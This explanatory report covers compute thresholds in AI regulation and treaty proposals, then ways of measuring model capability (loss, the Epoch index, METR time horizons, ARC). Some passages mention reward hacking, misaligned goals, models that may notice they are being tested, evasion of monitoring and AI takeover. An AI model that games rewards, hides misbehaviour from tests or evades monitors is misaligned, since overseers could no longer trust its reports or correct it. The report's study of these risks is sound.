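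Efficiency gains that grow with scale make past estimates of r too high, because companies were also enlarging their training runs. In an example Davidson gives with made-up numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But in a run of only 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods might match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the year's gain with computing held fixed is a factor of 2.5.

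*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a much more severe possibility, in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Beyond that limit, even a brilliant discovery would not raise capability without more chips. Gundlach and colleagues likewise suggest that limits on computing could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

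Davidson thinks the correction is small because companies probably compare their methods every few months, when training runs have not had time to grow much. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, measured progress against a design from before 2017. Davidson's argument is sensible, but it relies on a guess about what companies do in private, and he asks them to publish the measurements that would test it. If he is right, a company could build models far more capable than today's without using more operations to train any of them, and counting operations would not reveal the improvement.

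## Laws and treaty proposals that use a computing threshold

Several governments have set legal thresholds for the number of computing operations used to train an AI model. Developers whose models exceed these thresholds must run tests, report to the authorities or publish safety plans. None of these laws treats such a model as superintelligent, or even as human-level AI.

| Rule | Line | What it requires above the line | Status in December 2026 |
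|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity, unless the developer rebuts a presumption | In force, with full enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety information and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
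| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety protocols, mainly from large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Europe's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm across the European market. The main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 2026), the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the reasoning, describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do. It defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the law compares models with other AI systems rather than with people.

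A developer can work out in advance whether a model will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At six operations per parameter for each token, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer has to prove this, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that, under guidelines from July 2025, the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the argument fails, the strict rules apply.

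The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the quality of the training data, the number of users, how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. A developer who disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months.

A much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* gives this figure and reports that Epoch AI had already found at least 201 models trained with that much computing power.

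Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. By then, many observers already considered the threshold out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Act requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note had listed a review among the year's priorities, but the threshold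 in the official text was still 10²⁵ in July.

### The American laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. The order ended on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

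California kept the figure in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). The archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before releasing one, its developer must publish basic information about it. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

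Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Each company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in that plan. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

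California's law, unlike Europe's, has no procedure for covering models below its computing threshold. Taken literally, it therefore doesn't count Anthropic's models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP as frontier models, even those that advanced the frontier. The legislature partly foresaw this problem, noting that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

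New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. An earlier State Senate text combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a minimum training cost of $100 million. In March 2026 an amendment brought the act close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, again with a cut-off of $500 million, and lowers the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

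Laws also differ in which computing they count. The European recital includes the computing used to generate artificial training data, which California's definition doesn't mention. A small model trained on text written by a large one could therefore have a higher total under the European rules than under California's. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because many companies fine-tune the same model, and each would otherwise have to measure the total again.

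### Why lawmakers chose compute

A regulator who wants to examine a model before its release needs a way to identify it early. Heim and Koessler compare possible measures. Risk estimates and capability tests indicate danger better, but they are much harder to produce, and capability tests can't be run until the model exists. Nobody knows how many users a model will have until it is on the market. Training compute can be estimated before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the total without learning trade secrets. Compute is also roughly proportional to cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies.

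Heim and Koessler add that developers can't easily evade a threshold, since using less compute with the same method produces a less capable and therefore less risky model. This holds for large cuts, but a small cut can bring a model under the threshold with little effect on its capability. The developer with 10 trillion tokens could use 8 trillion, bringing total compute down to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. By the DeepMind scaling formula, the model's loss would rise only from about 1.842 to 1.848. A regulator can tolerate this if the threshold is well below the level of compute that causes concern, because a model just under it is then unlikely to be dangerous.

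They want the filter to ensure that regulators know about potentially dangerous models and that companies put enough effort into understanding them. Some precautions could apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but the company should be allowed to drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that, after the filter, a company would ideally decide by a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. But AI is too new for anyone to estimate its risks that confidently, so the paper recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which describe what a model must not be able to do unless it has extra safeguards.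 Testers can judge whether a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, for example, more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an attack.

In this scheme, a compute threshold is not used to decide whether a model is safe enough. The European and Californian laws work in much the same way. In Europe, exceeding the compute threshold leads to an evaluation, and in California, large developers that exceed it must set capability thresholds.

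### Hooker's critique

The computer scientist Sara Hooker rejected this approach in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so any fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. She also thought lawmakers overestimated how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale, and concluded that the thresholds then in use would probably fail to reduce risk.

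Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed the laws and overlooked that a threshold can serve as a mere filter. They agreed that better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability, but expected this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust. They also pointed out that regulators may have good reason to raise the threshold rather than lower it if models just above it turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper computing brings in many small developers.

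Events have supported Hooker's argument that thresholds become obsolete. Within about two years of the Act's entry into force, Europe's threshold was too low to single out the few most advanced models, and California's was too high to catch all of them. Heim and Koessler's reply answers the European problem well, because an unnecessary notification is a small burden on a company, but it is less convincing for California, where nobody examines a model that the threshold misses. A threshold used as a filter needs either a second way to catch such models, as Europe has, or a legislature that updates the number every year or two. Neither the EU nor California has changed its number so far.

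### Proposals to stop superintelligence

Some proposals would use a compute threshold to prohibit training rather than trigger an inspection. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre offers example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running one. The second limit is about the combined peak speed of the 100,000 chips that xAI connected in 2024. When a small model learns from a large one, Aguirre would count the compute used to train both.

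The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
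| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit all code and data in advance, use only approved techniques and need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

To enforce these rules, the coalition would also limit hardware. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Running at full speed, 16 chips perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

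The ban would have applied to models that were already common when Scher and colleagues wrote. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, and the coalition could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high could lead to human extinction. They would rather limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as "an available proxy". For legal purposes, their draft assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, even though the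 resulting model might be quite ordinary.

They cite as a precedent a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty is good evidence that governments can agree on a number and check it. But FLOP do not measure intelligence, whereas kilotons measure the explosive force that the treaty was meant to limit.

The AI Futures Project has a milder plan to limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its computing for this and 19 per cent to serve customers. They would cap the first share at 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by one year. They think this most likely won't be enough to prevent an AI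 takeover, so they want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable.

This cap covers experiments as well as final training runs, so it would slow the search for better methods, which a limit on individual models does not affect. But the computing used for research could still grow. A company that expanded its total computing 4.3-fold could keep capabilities research under 15 per cent of the total and still do as much of it as it had done at 64 per cent.

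The plan would also be hard to enforce. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them. On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen warn that these basic steps would not withstand determined cheating, though they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Classification is the hardest part, because research meant to make a model safer may also make it more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any job that improves capabilities at all, whatever its purpose. An auditor would therefore have to judge what each job achieved, which chip-hours don't measure.

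### Whether a low limit could be a safety margin

A limit can protect people even if nobody knows where the danger begins. A crane operator who doesn't know what weight would snap the cable can still refuse to lift anything heavier than the loads it has already carried safely. Raman and colleagues apply this principle to AI by recommending thresholds with "adequate margins of safety" to allow for uncertainty.

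The best argument for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is based on experience with existing models. By 2025 the public had been using models trained with about that much computation for some time, and none had caused a catastrophe. This evidence does not depend on any definition of intelligence or estimate of the brain's speed. The limit would also prevent many harmless models, and Scher and colleagues accept that it would sacrifice real benefits. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify losing them, so someone who thinks the chance is far smaller could reasonably reject the limit.

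The evidence applies only to the training methods people had at the time. If the danger started at 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods of 2025, an invented figure, a limit of 10²⁴ would leave a thousandfold margin. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, that margin would disappear in a little over six years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for the most capable models, it would disappear in less than four.

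Scher and colleagues expect the agreement may have to last for decades, so they would also ban research that makes training more efficient. If the ban held the improvement to 20 per cent a year, the same margin would last about 38 years. In the long run, safety would therefore depend more on the research ban than on the exact number of operations. Research is also harder to monitor than chips, because people can come up with good ideas without a data centre. The coalition would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with the researchers, who probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. A single discovery could still take it by surprise. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

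Existing models are another weakness of limits on training. Scher and colleagues conceded in November 2025 that such limits would not be enough once an AI could do much of the work of AI research, because it could find more efficient methods itself. A year later, AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, so the same limit would now give a smaller margin than it would have then.

The human brain is a reason not to fully trust even a very low limit. Cotra's lifetime anchor rests on a figure of 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the proposed ban begins. If the estimate is right, people reach human-level intelligence with roughly the most computing the agreement would allow. They start with a brain that evolution designed, and no known method lets a machine learn so much from so little computing. But Byrnes expects someone to find a method that would need only a single gaming chip, and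 the agreement would leave up to 16 much faster chips unmonitored. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not work against such a new approach. A low limit can provide a margin of safety against current methods, but the size of that margin against undiscovered methods is unknown.

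## Measuring what systems can do instead of what they run on

A count of training operations leaves out much of what makes a model capable, so researchers have looked for ways to measure the model itself. The simplest measure is how well it predicts text, but this still mainly reflects how much computing a developer put into pretraining and how well the developer used it. Other measures are based on exams, tasks with known human completion times, and how quickly a system learns something new.

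### Loss and perplexity

A model's loss on a text of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ)

Here p(xₜ) is again the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L, so loss is log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The values of −ln p are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is their average, 1.03, and the perplexity is 2.8. The model did about as well as if it had to choose among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Testers use text that was not in the training data, since a model could otherwise score well from memory.

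A limit based on loss should go out of date more slowly than one based on training compute, because when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain, loss falls even if the number of operations stays the same. A METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers loss to compute for this reason.

In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross the first limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Companies would then agree on the next limit in the same way.

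He began by publishing OpenAI's own losses, measured on code from the company's codebase:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Models expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

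Small differences in perplexity correspond to very large differences in ability, so a limit on perplexity would have to be precise. It would also have to come soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sharp bend is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

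Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure. The most practical one is that companies test on different text and train on different mixtures of data, so their losses are hard to compare. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 1.00 per token. Both predicted the file equally well, with a total loss of 200, even though the second has a higher loss per token.

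Dividing by bytes instead of tokens solves that part of the problem, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting the results this way. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The comparison was possible only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's private test data. A regulator would need test data that every company could use and none could train on.

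Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it misses advances outside pretraining. The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.60, but only about an eighth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects that near the minimum, ever smaller improvements in loss will correspond to ever larger gains in intelligence. If so, evenly spaced limits on loss would allow bigger jumps in ability when the models were most powerful.

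### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's losses too. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it was not enough as the basis for a limit. Part of his evidence is the comparison of OpenAI's models described earlier, which IT之家 reported. The table below sets it beside scores from the public version of the same capability index, which Epoch AI maintains:

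| Model | Loss | Score, Anthropic's version | Score, public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was clearly more capable on both versions of the index. Anthropic's models show a smaller mismatch between loss and capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

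Kaplan also expects companies to game a limit on loss, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. A company near the limit would want its base model to look slightly worse. It could, for instance, leave some computer code out of pretraining and add it at a later stage. Pachocki himself says that new methods can blur the line between stages.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that even a company that kept to the spirit of the limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. It could also use the delay to look for better training methods. Kaplan considers the shift to reinforcement learning dangerous in itself, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He adds that Anthropic's automated tests found less misbehaviour in those of its models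 that had more pretraining. The misalignment score was 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for the large Fable 5.2. He cautions that the larger models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures. He proposes testing finished models, testing directly whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, and having outside auditors work inside the companies. He also wants companies to wait before using a new model to build its successor.

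The two proposals partly overlap, since Pachocki also wanted "other measurements" in his limits. But Kaplan's figures show that a limit on loss alone would have failed with existing models. Loss is better as an early warning, because a developer can measure it before the later stages of training.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks are useful only briefly, because they can't distinguish between models that all score near zero or near 100 per cent. In November 2024 the best models scored 2 per cent on FrontierMath, a new set of very hard mathematics problems. A month later o3 scored 25.2 per cent (Pillay, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, 2024). By September 2026 models had reached 94 per cent, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026).

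The Epoch Capabilities Index, which both companies' models appear on above, combines many benchmarks so that the scale can outlast any one of them. It uses a formula from Ho and colleagues:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model scores 73 per cent when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88 per cent when it is two units above. If α is 3, a model one unit above scores 95 per cent.

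Starting with only the scores, a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that fit them best. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models link them. For example, if a third model beat the old one on an easy benchmark and lost to the new one on a hard benchmark, the new model is probably the best of the three.

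Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a unit is arbitrary too. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius set his scale by the freezing and boiling points of water. The scores are therefore not IQs, and none of them represents human level.

On this scale GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The 90 per cent confidence interval for Claude Fable 5's score is 159 to 166, too wide to distinguish the model from several rivals. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

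An index of this kind can reveal changes that a count of operations would not. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the acceleration.

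The formula describes a model's capability with a single number. Ho and colleagues say the assumption that one number is enough is false, and that they made it for simplicity. Some Claude models do better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. A highly specialised system may get a low score despite being excellent at its own job.

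It is also unclear whether equal steps on the scale represent equal improvements. Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, but this depends on the S-shaped curve used in the formula. A different S-shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others.

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues more generally that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. It criticizes Altman's remark that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If that were a definition of intelligence, computing power would mark superintelligence automatically, and no test of ability could show otherwise. As a claim about the world, it requires a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on those resources.

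As the essay says, being able to rank models doesn't prove that intelligence is a quantity. But the index does reflect more than its own conventions to some extent, because it predicts results on a quite different kind of measure. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizons are in hours of skilled human work, a unit that everyone understands. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

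1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

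The curve has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. It can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 40 hours and β is 1. The agent then has an 80 per cent chance of completing a 10-hour task, but for a 99 per cent chance the task must take a person no more than about 24 minutes. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take a great many more short tasks.

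The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works unaided. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the growth in METR's time horizon estimates from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. In May, METR began warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

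Most of the human times for the longest tasks were estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

METR added much longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Measured on these, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). At that rate, horizons would reach a working month in about seven or eight months, and METR would again need longer tasks. Paying three people $100 an hour to spend a month on each of a hundred tasks would cost about $5 million, and by the time they finished, the tasks might already be too short to measure the newest models.

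### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. Most jobs are messier, because someone has to work out what the customer wants, get a colleague to answer an email, or decide that the original plan was wrong. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own research. On work that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. By METR's definition, the horizon for this work in October was probably a little under three hours, less than a tenth of what METR measured on its own tasks a month later. Success also depended on the type of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time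 at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data of this kind that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figures are estimates and may not cover the same models that METR tested, but the gap is too large to ignore. The record of real work shows a lower level of ability than METR's chart does, but it still shows fast progress, since the success rate doubled in seven months.

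Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Models seem particularly weak at judgement. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to decisions that no program can check, such as which line of research to pursue.

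### How efficiently a system learns

A high score can come from a great deal of practice. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is therefore a poor measure of intelligence. Developers can produce almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, his formula is the average, over many tasks, of

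difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalisation is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. If two systems reach the same skill on the same new task, the one that needed ten times as much knowledge and practice is less intelligent.

Chollet designed a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape or dropping coloured blocks to the bottom. The person or machine has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but all of them need only basic ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

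GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of the puzzles in 2024. In December of that year o3 solved 76 per cent, although its pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. It solved 88 per cent when given 172 times as much computing for each puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles, so some of the gain probably came from experience with the format. Even so, the test, which measures learning, showed a large improvement that pretraining loss did not. The test's makers have since produced harder versions.

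The formula is much harder to apply than the test, because nobody can measure how much relevant experience a language model has gained from training on a large part of the internet, or how much evolution built into a child. Chollet's measure also differs from Bostrom's. A machine that made better discoveries than any scientist would meet Bostrom's definition even if it had needed a million times as much practice, and its effect on the world would be the same. Efficient learning matters to competence mainly because a system has to handle problems no one has prepared it for.

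### General intelligence as a profile

Other researchers define general intelligence by comparing a system with people across a list of abilities. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out five levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI). An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

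"Levels of AGI" rates a system's breadth separately from its performance, so a narrow system can be superhuman, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The paper defines artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms everyone across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including learning new skills. It rates the ChatGPT of 2023 at the "emerging" level of general ability.

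Their definition describes what a system can do without mentioning how it works, which fits the idea of competence well. But they didn't specify which tasks belong on the list or how many a system must master, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about the system's level.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems in ten equally weighted areas, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. The areas are based on a theory of human abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

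Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with a total score of 90 per cent could still be unable to form lasting memories, which would keep it from doing many jobs. Their theory also describes how abilities vary among people. People with large vocabularies tend to reason well, so a few tests can stand in for many abilities, but this pattern need not hold in machines.

Any single threshold requires a rule for combining strengths and weaknesses. Suppose the best person in each field scores 100, and a machine scores 300 in nine fields and 40 in a tenth. Its average is 274, far above human level, but its worst field is far below. Hendrycks and colleagues cap the credit for each area, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. With this cap, their score also can't show superintelligence, since a system far better than people gets the same 100 per cent as one that matches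 them.

A machine that far surpassed the best humans in nine fields out of ten could change the world without clearly being superintelligent. Bostrom's definition requires it to surpass them in "practically every field". Most people would say nine out of ten was enough if the tenth field were handwriting, but they might hesitate if it were judging what is worth doing.

### Best performance and reliable performance

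Most benchmarks give credit for getting each question right once. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, collects 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86 per cent when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question.

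Small error rates matter a great deal in long jobs. If every step must go right, a worker with a 97 per cent chance of success at each step would complete a five-step job about 86 per cent of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). The same worker would complete a 100-step job less than 5 per cent of the time, unless they noticed and fixed their mistakes.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. On questions chosen because models had trouble with them, visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text. Because the questions were selected this way, the results don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. They show that a system able to solve problems at the edge of mathematics can still misread a picture that a child would understand.

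METR's results are similarly uneven. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Whether a system's best or worst performance matters more depends on what it is used for. A mathematician can run a model a hundred times and keep the one correct proof, so the model's best performance matters more. A hospital that lets a model prescribe drugs needs to know how bad the model's worst answers are. Regulators worried about a dangerous ability should also look at best performance, since someone who wants to build a weapon may need to succeed only once.

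### How models can distort their own scores

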